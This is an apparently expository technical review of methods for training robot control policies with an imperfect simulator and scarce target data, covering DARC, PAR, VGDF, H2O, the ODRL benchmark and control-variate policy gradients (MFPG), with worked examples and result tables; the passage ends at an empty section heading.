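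A method collapses in a setting when it performs far below target-only training. Simulator-only training collapsed in 5 of the 15 main settings by final return and in 3 by performance over the whole of training. HalfCheetah's five friction settings could account for all five collapses by final return. The paper also covers 24 extra settings, which include the remaining pairings of robot and shift, and robots with a restricted joint to mimic a damaged motor. Simulator-only training collapsed in 8 of these by final return, again one in three, and in 7 over the whole of training. The extra settings had only five seeds each, too few for formal statistics. The mixed-data method collapsed in one main setting and one extra setting. Of two published correction methods, PAR collapsed in one main setting and DARC in five.

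### What could explain the pattern

The same friction multiples helped or did nothing on one robot and did harm on another, so the multiple of gravity or friction does not determine the outcome. For the Hopper, Liu and colleagues also measured how strongly the random variation in the simulator's updates matched that in the target's. The match weakened as the gap widened, from high at 0.8 times normal gravity to moderate at 2 times and close to zero at 5 times. But simulator-only training depends on whether the average update leads to a good target policy, which can happen even when the random variation doesn't match.

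Beyond this, the explanations are conjecture. Liu and colleagues suggest that the bias from wrong dynamics is sometimes "benign", so that what the robot learns transfers unusually well. That fits the results, but it doesn't let us predict which biases will be benign.

For the Hopper, the direction of the error may matter. Suppose that, under a policy trained in the simulator, the Hopper leaves the ground at 1 metre per second with its torso turning at 0.6 radians per second, and makes no correction in the air. The table shows what happens before it lands, given a tilt limit of 0.2 radians.

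| Gravity, as a multiple of normal | Error in vertical speed after 0.1 s (m/s) | Time in the air (s) | Torso rotation (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 (simulator) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Under half gravity, the robot stays in the air long enough to tip over. Under double gravity, it makes short, low hops and lands nearly upright, even though its speed is further from the simulator's prediction. The benefit would therefore be larger at double gravity than at half gravity. It can't last as gravity rises further, because a policy that learned to support the robot's normal weight will eventually let the torso sink below the height limit.

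The change in benefit may instead come from target-only training. The benefit is the difference between two returns, and both depend on the target. If doubled gravity makes hopping harder to learn from 100 steps at a time, target-only training gets worse and the simulator looks better by comparison, whether or not its policy transfers well. Comparing the raw returns at each gravity level would help to separate changes in target-only training from changes in transfer.

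The task rules could explain why HalfCheetah differs. In Hopper and Walker2d, a policy that has learned to balance in the simulator can earn the reward for staying upright in the target even if it moves badly, while a learner with little data may spend most of its time falling. HalfCheetah has no such reward, and its return comes from pushing against the floor, which a change in friction affects.

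None of this explains very well why HalfCheetah did worse at 0.8 and 1.2 times normal friction, where the simulator was nearly right. The training procedure may be part of the cause. Simulator-only training used the learning rate and other settings that Liu and colleagues had tuned for the target-only learner, with batches of 100 steps. The reference learner with 15 times more data was tuned separately and ended up with batches of 3,072. If settings tuned for small batches work badly with batches of 10,000, simulator-only training on HalfCheetah would do worse even with perfect physics. A run at normal friction would test this, but the five friction levels don't include it.

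### Limits of the experiment

Target-only training is a weak baseline because REINFORCE throws away each batch after one update, whereas many newer algorithms store old transitions and learn from them repeatedly. Liu and colleagues note that such algorithms tend to have less noisy learning targets and are limited mainly by bias. A simulator that mostly supplies low-noise data would help them less, so against a stronger baseline some of the gains on the Hopper and Walker2d might vanish and the harm on HalfCheetah might be larger.

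The first version of the paper shows how poorly a learner with small batches can perform. It also tested PPO, a more modern relative of REINFORCE, on a Hopper with normal gravity and episodes of 500 steps. After a million steps with limited target data per update, PPO's average return was 337, compared with 784 for a reference run with more data. A Hopper that stood still would have earned about 500.

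The data budget is also unusual. A million target steps is 200 times what Lyu and colleagues allow in their test problems, and it amounts to two hours of continuous hopping, which would be demanding for a real robot. The learner is short of data mainly because it can use only 100 steps at a time. These results therefore don't show when simulator data would help or harm an efficient learner with 5,000 target steps in total, which is closer to a roboticist's situation.

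The target environment is also a simulation. It differs from the training simulator only in either gravity or friction, which is off by the same factor everywhere and throughout training. A real robot would add sensor noise, delays and contact errors that vary from one movement to the next. Liu and colleagues leave tests on hardware to future work.

Finally, a multiple of gravity or friction is a crude measure of the dynamics gap. Friction shows this most clearly, because it limits how hard a foot can push sideways before it slips. Suppose a foot pushes sideways with 0.6 times the force that presses it to the floor, and the simulator's friction coefficient is 1. The foot grips in the simulator and at 0.8, 1.2, 2 and 5 times normal friction, so the gap for that step is almost zero at all of those levels. At half normal friction it slips. A robot that always pushed this gently would be nearly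 unaffected by five times normal friction but badly affected by half. Some of the irregularity in the results may therefore come from measuring the gap this way. A gap measured in the states each robot visits might predict the outcome better, but the experiment doesn't include that measurement.

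## Correcting simulator data one transition at a time

A simulator's errors are rarely spread evenly across transitions. A simulator with the wrong friction is still accurate for steps in which no foot slips, and one that ignores a damaged joint is accurate except when the robot tries to bend that joint too far. A learner can therefore judge each simulator transition separately, then change its reward, reduce its weight or discard it. Four widely tested methods of this kind are DARC, PAR, VGDF and H2O.

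To judge a transition, the learner has to estimate what the target environment would have done, using only the scarce target data. These data can be enough for that even when they are too few to train a good policy, because predicting one step is usually easier than predicting a whole episode. The Hopper's next state, for example, depends on the current state and three torques, while its return depends on everything that happens over as many as 1,000 steps.

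### DARC

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020) introduced DARC, short for "domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers", in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*. The policy practises only in the simulator, but DARC adds a correction to the reward of every transition:

correction = log (target probability of the next state / simulator probability of the next state).

The correction uses the natural logarithm. It is zero if the next state is equally likely in both environments. If the next state is ten times as likely in the simulator as in the target, the correction is log(1/10), or about −2.3. A Hopper travelling at two metres per second receives a reward of about 3 per step, so this cancels roughly three quarters of it. If the next state is a thousand times as likely in the simulator, the correction is about −6.9, which makes the Hopper's reward for that step negative. The correction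 is positive if the next state is more likely in the target.

Eysenbach and colleagues derive the formula by treating control as a matching problem. They define an ideal distribution over episodes in the target, in which an episode is more probable the more reward it earns and the better it fits the target's dynamics. They then look for the policy whose simulated episodes come closest to this distribution. This policy maximises the reward plus a bonus for acting randomly plus the correction above, an objective that favours simulated episodes that earn a lot and could also have happened in the target.

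The learner doesn't know either probability, so it estimates their ratio with two classifiers:

1. It collects transitions in the simulator with its current policy, plus one target transition for about every ten simulated ones, and stores the two kinds separately.
2. It trains one classifier to estimate, from the state, action and next state, whether a transition came from the simulator or the target. It trains another to do the same from the state and action alone.
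3. It converts both estimates to log odds and subtracts the second from the first, which gives the correction.
4. It trains the policy on the simulator transitions with corrected rewards, and repeats.

Suppose the classifier that sees the next state gives odds of 20 to 1 that a transition came from the simulator, and the classifier that sees only the state and action gives odds of 2 to 1. The factor of 2 reflects only that this state and action are more common in the simulator data. The remaining factor of 10 is due to the dynamics, so the correction is −2.3. With a single classifier it would be −3.0, and the policy would be penalized for visiting states that are merely rare in the target data. Eysenbach and colleagues found that DARC did considerably worse without the second classifier. They also had to add random noise to the classifiers' inputs, because otherwise the classifiers probably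 overfitted the few target transitions.

DARC makes two assumptions. The first is that every transition possible in the target is also possible in the simulator. The policy never trains on target transitions, so it can't learn a movement that the simulator doesn't produce. The second is that the target's best policy earns a similar return in the simulator. DARC doesn't require the simulator's best policy to do well in the target. If the best target policy's returns in the two environments, including the bonus for randomness, differ by at most d, a policy that maximises the exactly corrected reward comes within 2d of the best possible target return. Jiang's optimism condition is similar, since it also excludes simulators that underestimate the best real policy's return. An engineer can't easily check DARC's second assumption, because that requires the policy they are trying to find.

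Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on a simulated arm, a HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant, each with a joint that works in the simulator but not in the target. In a fourth problem, a HalfCheetah could earn reward by running in either direction, but an obstacle blocked the easier, backward direction in the target. Training only in the simulator did considerably worse than training on plentiful target data in all four problems. In three of them, DARC matched or beat the final return from training on plentiful target data, with a fifth to a tenth as much target experience. Fine-tuning, which trains in the simulator and then in the target, did about as well as DARC on the arm and on the HalfCheetah with the broken joint.

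These problems suit DARC because the robot has other ways to move. Eysenbach and colleagues report that it worked best on tasks the robot could complete in many ways in the simulator, only some of which suited the target's dynamics. One limitation they name is that the simulator has to be sufficiently random. For example, doubling gravity changes the Hopper's vertical velocity by 0.08 metres per second in one airborne step. The correction for this same error depends on how much random noise both environments add to that velocity. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, the average correction is only −0.5. If it is 0.02, the average correction is −8, more than twice the step's reward. With no noise, the next state is impossible in the target and the penalty is infinite.

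*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) points out that DARC's policy usually earns a lower return in the target than in the simulator. The policy's simulated episodes resemble good target episodes, but the same policy produces different episodes in the target. The paper's method, DARAIL, uses DARC's simulated episodes as demonstrations and trains a new policy to reproduce them under the target's dynamics.

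### PAR

PAR, which Lyu and other researchers proposed in 2024, also penalises simulator transitions, but measures the mismatch differently. It trains two networks on target data only. One, f, turns a state into a list of 256 numbers. The other, g, takes that list and an action, and predicts the list for the next state. For a simulator transition from state s through action a to next state s′, PAR replaces the reward r with

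r − β · ‖g(f(s), a) − f(s′)‖²,

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of squared differences between the two lists, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the squared mismatch is 4 and β is 0.5, the transition loses 2 points of reward. Unlike DARC's correction, this one is never a bonus. PAR also trains the policy on both kinds of data, with the target rewards left as they are, so the policy can learn from movements that the simulator doesn't produce.

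PAR relies on g predicting the next state well, which is hard if the target environment's dynamics are random. Suppose the simulator is perfect but the next state varies from one attempt to the next. The best prediction g can make is the average outcome, so individual outcomes differ from it and PAR penalises correct data. *DADiff* (2026), which proposes a rival method, attributes the problem to PAR's assumption that each state and action correspond to exactly one representation of the next state. In its tests, PAR's return fell significantly as the dynamics became more random, while the rival method's did not.

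### VGDF and H2O

Both penalties measure how wrong a transition is, which may have little to do with how much the error matters. In the earlier mat example, either landing is worth 10 and a fall is worth 0. A simulator that swaps the probabilities of landing on the left half (0.7) and the right half (0.1) leaves the average value at 8, while one that moves 0.05 of the probability from the right half to falls lowers it to 7.5. DARC's correction averages −1.17 in the first simulator and −0.02 in the second, so it penalises the harmless error more than 50 times as heavily as the harmful one.

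*Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes VGDF, or value-guided data filtering, which compares values instead. The learner fits several models of the target's dynamics to the target data. For each simulator transition, every model predicts where the same action would have led in the target, and a value network estimates the value of each predicted state. The learner fits a normal distribution to these values and computes the likelihood of the value of the simulator's next state under it. It then trains the value network on the target data and the 25% of simulator transitions in each batch with the highest likelihood. A landing on the wrong half of the mat passes this filter easily because its value is close to the values of the predicted landings.

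VGDF therefore assumes that the models and the value network are accurate enough to judge simulated transitions. It is also weak in random environments because it checks one outcome at a time. If the models' predictions matched the real odds on the mat, the predicted values would average 8 with a standard deviation of 4. A simulated landing would be half a standard deviation from the average, and a simulated fall would be two standard deviations away. The filter would discard falls first, even though a fifth of real steps end in a fall, and the learner would overrate the action.

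H2O (Niu et al., 2022) is meant for cases where the real data are fixed but the simulator can be run freely. It uses DARC's classifiers but turns the probability ratio into a weight, so a transition that is ten times likelier in the simulator than in the target counts a tenth as much when the value network trains on it. H2O also lowers its value estimates for simulated actions, most strongly where the dynamics gap is large, and raises them for actions in the real data. It assumes that the simulator can produce every transition the target can, because weighting can't add missing transitions.

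Exact weights remove the bias. In the simulator with the swapped halves, left landings get a weight of 7, right landings 1/7 and falls 1, which reproduces the target's probabilities. But these weights increase variance, because a few left landings have most of the total weight. A thousand simulator transitions are only about as useful as 200 from the target.

Practitioners often limit the weights to keep training stable, but this can bring the bias back. Lyu et al. and Xu et al. both tested simple reweighting baselines with a maximum weight of 1. On the mat, this limit reduces the weight of left landings from 7 to 1, so falls make up half of the total weight and the estimated average is 5. The uncorrected simulator gives the correct average, 8.

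Xu and colleagues compared VGDF and H2O when the simulator data were a fixed dataset and the learner could take 100,000 steps in the target, the reverse of H2O's usual setting. Their version of VGDF also kept the policy close to the actions in the dataset. The table lists average returns over five seeds. Pooling means drawing half of each batch from each source.

| Target robot | Simulator-only | Pooling | H2O | VGDF |
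|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, broken back thigh | 1,128 | 2,439 | 5,761 | 4,834 |
| HalfCheetah, no thighs | 361 | 2,211 | 3,023 | 3,910 |
| Hopper, broken hips | 155 | 2,607 | 2,435 | 2,785 |
| Hopper, short feet | 399 | 2,144 | 868 | 3,060 |
| Walker2d, broken right thigh | 1,453 | 709 | 3,743 | 3,000 |
| Walker2d, no right thigh | 975 | 872 | 2,600 | 3,293 |

VGDF did best on four robots and H2O on two. However, on the Hopper with short feet, H2O's return was less than half that of pooling, and below the roughly 1,000 that a Hopper can earn by standing still. The comparison doesn't include target-only training, so it doesn't show whether the simulator data helped.

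In a separate test, the learner also collected its own simulator data, ten steps for every target step. VGDF matched or beat a policy trained on a million target steps in four of eight settings, although fine-tuning beat VGDF in two. Xu and colleagues also tried training on all the simulator data without a filter, which worked exceptionally well when the target robot had restricted joints but failed when its limbs had a different size. They suggest that restricted joints are the smaller change, but by their own value-based measure, applied to Ant, the change in limb size was smaller.

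### The ODRL benchmark

Each of these papers tested its method on its own problems. Lyu and colleagues created ODRL to compare the methods on the same problems with the same code. In its main experiment, each learner takes a million steps in the simulator and 100,000 in the target, with five random seeds. The limit of 5,000 target transitions applies when the target data are a fixed dataset. The problems include Ant and Walker2d under changed gravity, friction, joint ranges and limb sizes, an Ant navigating a maze, and a robot hand that twirls a pen or opens a door. All the learners build on soft actor-critic, which stores old transitions and learns from them repeatedly. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy in the target and 100 to an expert one.

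No method was best on every task. PAR had the best scores on the walking robots but failed on the hand, where its value estimates often grew far too high. VGDF did about as well as PAR at walking and also did poorly on the hand, possibly because the hand's dynamics are hard to model. Only DARC and the reweighting baseline did comparatively well on the hand. No method made meaningful progress in the maze.

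Pooling the data without any correction did well under many of the changes, perhaps partly because of how the learner draws its batches. Target data make up only 9% of what it collects but half of what it trains on, so it reuses each target transition about ten times as often as each simulated one. Where both kinds of data cover the same state and action equally, a half-and-half mixture has half the simulator's dynamics gap. Fixed shares also prevent the simulator data from outweighing the target data, which happened in the earlier speed estimate.

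Careful training may matter more than correcting transitions. When the simulator data were a fixed dataset, RLPD did very well on many problems and was the only method to do consistently well on the hand, although it doesn't correct for differences in dynamics. It averages out errors with ten value networks and uses layer normalisation, a standard technique, to stop value estimates from growing too high.

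Simulator data from better policies didn't reliably lead to better learned policies either. Lyu and colleagues gave the learners fixed datasets from policies of different quality, and on many problems the expert's data led to worse results than data from a mediocre policy. They note that a fixed dataset may contain few transitions that are consistent with the target's dynamics. An expert's data could be especially limited in this way, because an expert rarely stumbles, so its data show little about recovering when the target's dynamics disrupt its gait.

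The size of the gap was again a poor guide to how well the methods would learn. Ant's ankle joints normally bend between 30 and 70 degrees. In the hardest version of one problem, they bend only between 30 and 38 degrees in the target, a fifth of the normal range. Nearly all the methods still learned quite good policies from half a million simulator steps and only 5,000 target transitions. Perhaps Ant can walk well with stiff ankles, and the simulator is wrong about movements that a good policy doesn't need.

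Performance in the simulator also did not predict performance in the target. On Ant with half the normal friction, VGDF did well in the target and badly in the simulator, while DARC and the reweighting baseline did well in the simulator and badly in the target. Choosing between these policies by their simulator returns would therefore have meant picking one that did badly in the target.

ODRL has two weaknesses as evidence about when simulator data help or harm learning. Lyu and colleagues ran most methods with the same training settings on every problem, which they acknowledge may explain some of the poor scores. The baselines also leave out training on target data alone, so the best-scoring method on a problem may still do worse than ignoring the simulator.

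### DARC and PAR under the wrong gravity and friction

Liu and colleagues did include target-only training when they tested DARC and PAR in their 15 main gravity and friction settings. Both methods originally used soft actor-critic, but they replaced it with REINFORCE so that all methods would share a learner. They kept the classifiers, the representation networks and the reward corrections. The results therefore show how well the corrections work with a learner that discards its data after each update, and may not apply to the original versions.

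Where simulator-only training already helped, as on Walker2d at 0.8 to 2 times normal friction, DARC and PAR generally beat target-only training by a statistically significant margin. On Hopper at half gravity, where simulator-only training made no clear difference, neither method was significantly better than target-only training.

DARC and PAR differed most on HalfCheetah. At friction levels from 0.5 to 2 times normal, DARC and simulator-only training both had significantly lower final returns than target-only training. PAR had a significantly higher return than target-only training, and the highest of all the methods tested. At five times normal friction, DARC and PAR both had returns far below that of target-only training.

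The next table compares the collapse counts. Liu and colleagues count a collapse when a method's median is below half the median from target-only training.

| Method | 15 main settings, final return | 15 main settings, whole of training | 24 extra settings, final return | 24 extra settings, whole of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator-only | 5 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| DARC | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| PAR | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

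DARC collapsed almost as often as uncorrected simulator-only training, possibly because of the noise that Liu and colleagues added to the classifiers' inputs, as the original method requires. They tried standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 and chose 0.5. Unless the inputs are rescaled first, noise of that size almost completely hides a velocity difference of 0.08 metres per second. The correction would then be close to zero, making DARC nearly the same as simulator-only training.

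PAR's advantage may not come from its penalty. About 5% of the data in each of its updates came from the target, while DARC's policy learned only from the simulator. PAR also used 20 simulator steps for each target step, compared with DARC's 100. Running PAR without the target data, or DARC with some, would show how much of the difference is due to the penalty.

PAR also needed more tuning than DARC, which used one configuration for all three robots. PAR's results depended strongly on β, and the best value varied between robots, so Liu and colleagues used 0.5 for the Hopper, 0.1 for Walker2d and 1.0 for HalfCheetah. They chose β by testing four values in target environments with gravity and friction at 0.8 and 2 times normal. Six of the 15 main settings were among those environments, although the final runs used new seeds. The tuning did not include any of the settings at five times normal,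 where PAR failed on HalfCheetah. Even with this tuning, PAR's returns often varied widely between seeds.

Tuning β on a real robot would use target data. If each run takes the full million target steps, trying four values once each uses four million, which is four times the limit that made the simulator necessary.

### When the correction removes what the policy needs

Xu and colleagues object that penalising transitions with a large dynamics gap can keep the learner away from states that a good target policy has to pass through. They show this on a small grid, where an agent has to leave a room and reach a goal. The simulator and target have different layouts, and at four positions an action that matters for the route leads to different next states. DARC penalised those actions so heavily that its agent never left the room. The penalty was unnecessary because those next states had nearly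 the same value in the target. VGDF, which compares values, learned the route.

Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and that the only way out of the room is a transition a thousand times more likely in the simulator than in the target environment. Leaving then gives a reward of 1 − 6.9 = −5.9 and staying gives 0, so the agent stays.

Whether the objection applies depends on which transitions good target policies use. A robot with a broken joint can't bend that joint, so its good policies don't rely on bending it, and DARC's penalty removes only movements that would fail anyway. Changed gravity, however, affects every step in the air. With the small amount of noise in the earlier example, each airborne step of a Hopper under doubled gravity has a penalty of about 8 and a reward of about 3. Standing on a straight leg is nearly the same under either gravity and has a reward of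 1, so the corrected reward favours a Hopper that doesn't hop. Adding more noise to the classifiers would prevent this, but it would also hide the errors the penalty is meant to catch.

VGDF addresses only part of the objection. It keeps simulator transitions that lead to the wrong state if the value is right, but it can't supply a transition that the simulator never produces. PAR can learn such transitions, but only from its small amount of target data. MOBODY, which Guo and colleagues proposed in 2025 for fixed datasets, fits a model of the target's dynamics and trains the policy on transitions the model generates, including some that appear in neither dataset.

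Such a method depends on how accurate a model can be learned from the scarce target data. Xu and colleagues also tested GARAT, which uses learned dynamics models to change the simulator's actions so that the results look more like the target's. It failed in almost all of their eight settings, even with 100,000 target steps, which they attribute to inaccurate models. The states that the simulator gets most wrong are also the hardest to model if the target data contain few visits to them.

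## Using the simulator only to reduce variance

DARC, PAR, VGDF and H2O train on simulator transitions, so any error that their corrections miss can end up in the policy. With a control variate, the learner uses simulated episodes only to estimate whether the target episodes were lucky or unlucky, and adjusts the target result to compensate.

Suppose the engineer wants to estimate the Hopper's average forward speed from 100 target episodes, and this time each one has a simulated twin that starts in the same state and repeats the policy's random choices. The target episodes average 1.95 metres per second, their twins average 2.25, and 10,000 other simulated episodes average 2.20. The twins were 0.05 faster than the other simulated episodes, which suggests that the random choices in these 100 episodes happened to produce higher speeds. The target average is then probably a little high too,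 so the engineer lowers it by slightly less than 0.05. The simulated Hopper runs about 0.3 too fast, but that error is in both 2.25 and 2.20, so the subtraction removes it.

### The derivation

Let T be the result of one target episode, S the result of its twin, and m the simulator's true mean. For any fixed number c, define

Z = T + c(S − m).

The average of S − m is zero, so Z has the same average as T. Z is therefore an unbiased estimate of the target mean for any value of c, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is.

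The choice of c does affect the variance. Since m is a constant, it contributes nothing, and

Var(Z) = Var(T) + 2c·Cov(T, S) + c²·Var(S).

The covariance, Cov(T, S), is positive if T and S tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives the best value,

c = −Cov(T, S) / Var(S).

The correlation r is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it always lies between −1 and 1. Substituting the best c into the variance gives

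Var(Z) = (1 − r²)·Var(T).

The table shows the results of this for the 100 target episodes when T and S both have a standard deviation of 1. Without the simulator, the average of those episodes has a squared error of 0.01.

| Correlation r | Best c | Variance factor, 1 − r² | Squared error | Target episodes needed for the same error without a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 526 |
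| 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.51 | 0.0051 | 196 |
| 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.91 | 0.0091 | 110 |
| −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.0019 | 526 |

A correlation of −0.9 is as useful as one of 0.9, because c changes sign to match. The benefit drops quickly as the correlation weakens, and the textbook chapter *Variance Reduction Techniques* concludes that a control variate needs a rather high correlation to be worthwhile.

The errors in the table do not depend on the simulator's bias b. When the simulated and target episodes were independent, the best weighting had a squared error of 0.0021 at b = 0.05 and 0.0080 at b = 0.2, and the engineer had to know b to find that weighting. With twins and a correlation of 0.9, the error is 0.0019 at either bias.

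### Estimating the simulator mean and the coefficient

In practice the engineer knows neither m nor c. The mean is the easier of the two, because simulated episodes are cheap. Gorodetsky, Geraci and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalized Approximate Control Variate Framework for Multifidelity Uncertainty Quantification*, show that Z stays unbiased for a fixed c if an unbiased estimate replaces m. For n pairs and N separate simulated episodes, their variance formula gives a best factor of

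1 − r²·N / (N + n).

When r = 0.9, the fraction of variance that remains is about 0.60 with as many extra episodes as pairs, 0.46 with twice as many, and 0.20 with 90 times as many, which is almost the full reduction.

The coefficient c is harder to estimate because the engineer has few target episodes. If the engineer uses the same episodes to estimate c and to compute the average, c depends on the random variation it is meant to correct, and c(S − m) may no longer average exactly zero. Szechtman (2003) explains in *Control Variates Techniques for Monte Carlo Simulation* that if T and S follow a joint normal distribution, Z remains unbiased, but estimating c multiplies its variance by (n − 2)/(n − 3). This adds 1% with 100 pairs and 14% with ten, and doubles the variance with four. A control variate then reduces the variance only if the correlation exceeds about 0.10 with 100 pairs, 0.35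 with ten or 0.71 with four, and the engineer would do better to ignore the simulator if the correlation is weaker.

Having few real trials can also make the result look more certain than it is. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* found that an optimistic estimate of c can then produce confidence intervals that contain the true value less often than they should.

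### The multi-fidelity policy gradient

Liu and colleagues built their method, the multi-fidelity policy gradient (MFPG), on REINFORCE, whose updates from 100 target steps are right on average but very noisy. T and S are now scores for a run of the policy. At each step, the learner multiplies the logarithm of the probability of the chosen torques by how much better things went afterwards than the value network had predicted. The score is the average over the run, and REINFORCE changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises it. Each MFPG update has six steps:

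1. The learner draws a sequence of random numbers and runs the policy in the target environment for 100 steps. Each torque equals the mean from the policy network plus the network's spread times a random number.
2. It resets the simulator to the starting state of the target run and repeats the run there with the same random numbers. The torques can still differ, because the two robots drift into different states and the network's outputs depend on the state.
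3. It runs the policy for another 9,000 steps in the simulator with new random numbers.
4. It computes all the scores and averages those from the extra runs to estimate m.
5. It estimates c from the pairs, using running averages in which the newest batch has a weight of 5%. If the correlation in the newest batch is negative, it leaves out the simulator term for that update.
6. It changes the policy's weights in the direction that raises the average of T + c(S − m), updates the value network with the target data, and starts again.

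If the simulator were perfect and had no randomness, the two halves of each pair would be identical, c would be −1, and T and S would cancel. Only m would be left, so the learner would in effect train on the 9,000 extra simulator steps. If the pairs were uncorrelated, c would be near zero and the update would be nearly the same as in target-only training.

*Multifidelity Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Khairy and Balaprakash, 2022) had already used control variates for problems with few states and actions, and derived the same factor of 1 − r² for the estimated value of each action. Its method repeats the same actions in both environments. Repeating the random numbers instead lets the policy react to the state it is actually in and also works for continuous torques.

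Sharing the random numbers matters most when the simulator is nearly right. On a Hopper with 1.2 times normal friction, MFPG learned much faster with shared random numbers than without them. At half normal friction the difference was much smaller, because the different physics soon made the paired runs diverge even when they shared random numbers.

Liu and colleagues also measured the variance directly on the Hopper at 1.2 times normal friction. They saved policies at 18 points during training and collected 200 batches with each. At most of these points, MFPG reduced the variance of the scores far more than subtracting the value network's prediction did, and it narrowed the gap to target-only batches ten times as large.

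### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues prove that MFPG converges to a locally optimal policy for the target environment, meaning one where the slope of the average target return with respect to the policy's weights is zero. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- Rewards are bounded in both environments.
- The probabilities of the policy's actions change smoothly as the weights change, without arbitrarily steep or abrupt changes.
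- The target-only update is right on average and has limited variance.
- The correlation between paired scores never falls below some fixed positive size, ignoring its sign, whatever the policy's weights.
- The learner's steps shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

The theorem holds for a dynamics gap of any size. DARC's guarantee is about the best policy in the target environment, but it requires that policy to do well in the simulator too. MFPG's guarantee doesn't have this requirement, but it covers only local optima, which may be far from the best policy.

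The theorem also gives an upper bound on the slope after a given number of updates. Part of this bound comes from how far the policy has to improve and part from the noise in the updates. MFPG multiplies the noise part by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it and leaves the other part unchanged. Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that MFPG is faster on every problem. The proof also applies the factor 1 − r² to the variance of the weight update, but the derivation above establishes it for the variance of the score, and the two need not shrink by the same amount. Convergence depends on the update being unbiased, which is exactly true for a fixed c but only approximately true when the learner estimates c from the same batch.

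### Results in the 15 settings

MFPG had a significantly higher average final return than target-only training in all eight Hopper and Walker2d settings at 0.5 to 2 times normal gravity or friction. No other method in the comparison did so in all eight. In the Hopper at half gravity, MFPG improved significantly on target-only training, while simulator-only training, DARC and PAR did not. Simulator data can therefore help even where a policy trained on them alone has no advantage. At five times normal gravity or friction, MFPG did about as well as target-only training on both robots.

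On HalfCheetah at 0.5 to 2 times normal friction, where simulator-only training and DARC did significant harm, MFPG matched target-only training. At five times normal friction, its return followed that of target-only training early on, then became unstable and ended lower on average. It still performed relatively well over training as a whole, while the other methods that used simulator data struggled throughout. Liu and colleagues suspect that noise in the estimate of c caused the instability. This is plausible because, when the correlation is weak, a poor estimate of c adds noise and the simulator data can remove very little of it.

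MFPG collapsed in one of the 15 main settings and one of the 24 extra settings when measured by final return, and in none when measured over the whole of training. PAR also collapsed only once in the main settings, and it beat MFPG on HalfCheetah at 0.5 to 2 times normal friction. The case for MFPG over PAR therefore rests on its consistency on the other two robots and on ease of tuning. Liu and colleagues tuned only one MFPG parameter, the weight of the running averages, and tried three values for it, while PAR needed a different penalty for each robot.

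### Correlation as a measure of usefulness

In the Hopper experiments with altered gravity, MFPG's advantage over target-only training shrank as the correlation fell. The advantage was largest at 0.8 times normal gravity, where the correlation was high, and smaller at twice normal gravity, where the correlation was moderate. At five times normal gravity, the correlation was close to zero and the two learning curves were nearly the same.

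An engineer can estimate the correlation from the same pairs the learner collects for its updates. In the earlier problems, a learner could use biased data safely only if an outside source provided an upper limit on the bias. A control variate doesn't need this limit, because the bias cancels.

But a simulator with a low correlation can still be useful for other purposes. In the grip problem, the both-high simulator overrated both grips by 0.20, and the engineer still chose the better one by using it. If its simulated attempts are independent of the real ones, the correlation is zero and using them as a control variate doesn't reduce variance. To create a correlation, the engineer would have to match something that affects both outcomes, such as the exact position of the part before each attempt.

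MFPG can copy the starting state and the policy's random numbers, but it can't copy random events in the target environment, such as a gust of wind. Hemo and colleagues analysed this limit for a control variate that helps to train a value network. The noise in a target-only update comes from which states and actions happen to be in the target data, and from the randomness of what follows them. The simulator can reduce only the first kind. If each kind contributes half the variance, even a perfect simulator with unlimited data can at most halve the total variance. MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so the 15 settings don't test this limit.

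Hemo and colleagues' method resets the simulator to each recorded target state, repeats the recorded action and compares the average value of what follows. Their bound on the remaining variance depends on how much these averages differ between the simulator and the target. By that measure, the simulator that swapped the two halves of the mat would be an excellent control variate, since both halves have a value of 10. In tests on several MuJoCo tasks, the method generally matched or outperformed pooling, PAR and VGDF. It also works with soft actor-critic, so control variates can help learners that use data more efficiently than REINFORCE.

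### A simulator with the reward reversed

Liu and colleagues also trained a Hopper policy with a simulator whose reward was the negative of the target's. Simulator-only training failed completely because the policy learned to end the episode as quickly as possible. Target-only training made limited progress with small batches. MFPG did substantially better than both.

The reversed reward makes the scores in each pair negatively correlated, so the best c is positive. A target run with an unusually high score is usually paired with a simulator run with an unusually low one, so adding c(S − m) lowers the target score. The learner normally leaves out the simulator term when the correlation is negative, so it had to be made to keep the term for this experiment.

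If the physics is the same in both environments, a simulator with a reversed reward is as useful to MFPG as a perfect one. The paired runs are identical and their scores differ only in sign, so the correlation is exactly −1. A simulated reward for something unrelated to hopping would be a harder test, because the correlation could be close to zero.

### Costs of using the simulator this way

When the simulator is good, MFPG gains less than methods that rely more on simulator data. On the Hopper at 1.2 times normal gravity and on Walker2d at 0.8 to 2 times normal friction, it improved on target-only training by less than DARC and PAR did. A control variate only makes the target-only update less noisy, so the policy can't use the simulator to practise movements it has not yet tried in the target.

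The gains also shrink as the target data per update increases. On the Hopper at 1.2 times normal friction, MFPG clearly beat target-only training with batches of 100 and 200 target steps. Above 500 steps (four seconds of hopping), the two methods were about equal, apart from a small but significant gain for MFPG at 2,000. Every run used a million target steps in total, so larger batches also meant fewer updates.

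The simulator must let the learner start an episode from any state it chooses. Joint positions and velocities are simple to set, but Liu and colleagues left the four-legged Ant out of their tests because its observations and rewards depend on contact forces, which they could not reset reliably. On a physical robot, the engineer would also have to measure the starting state accurately enough to copy it into the simulator.

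### Raising the correlation at the price of bias

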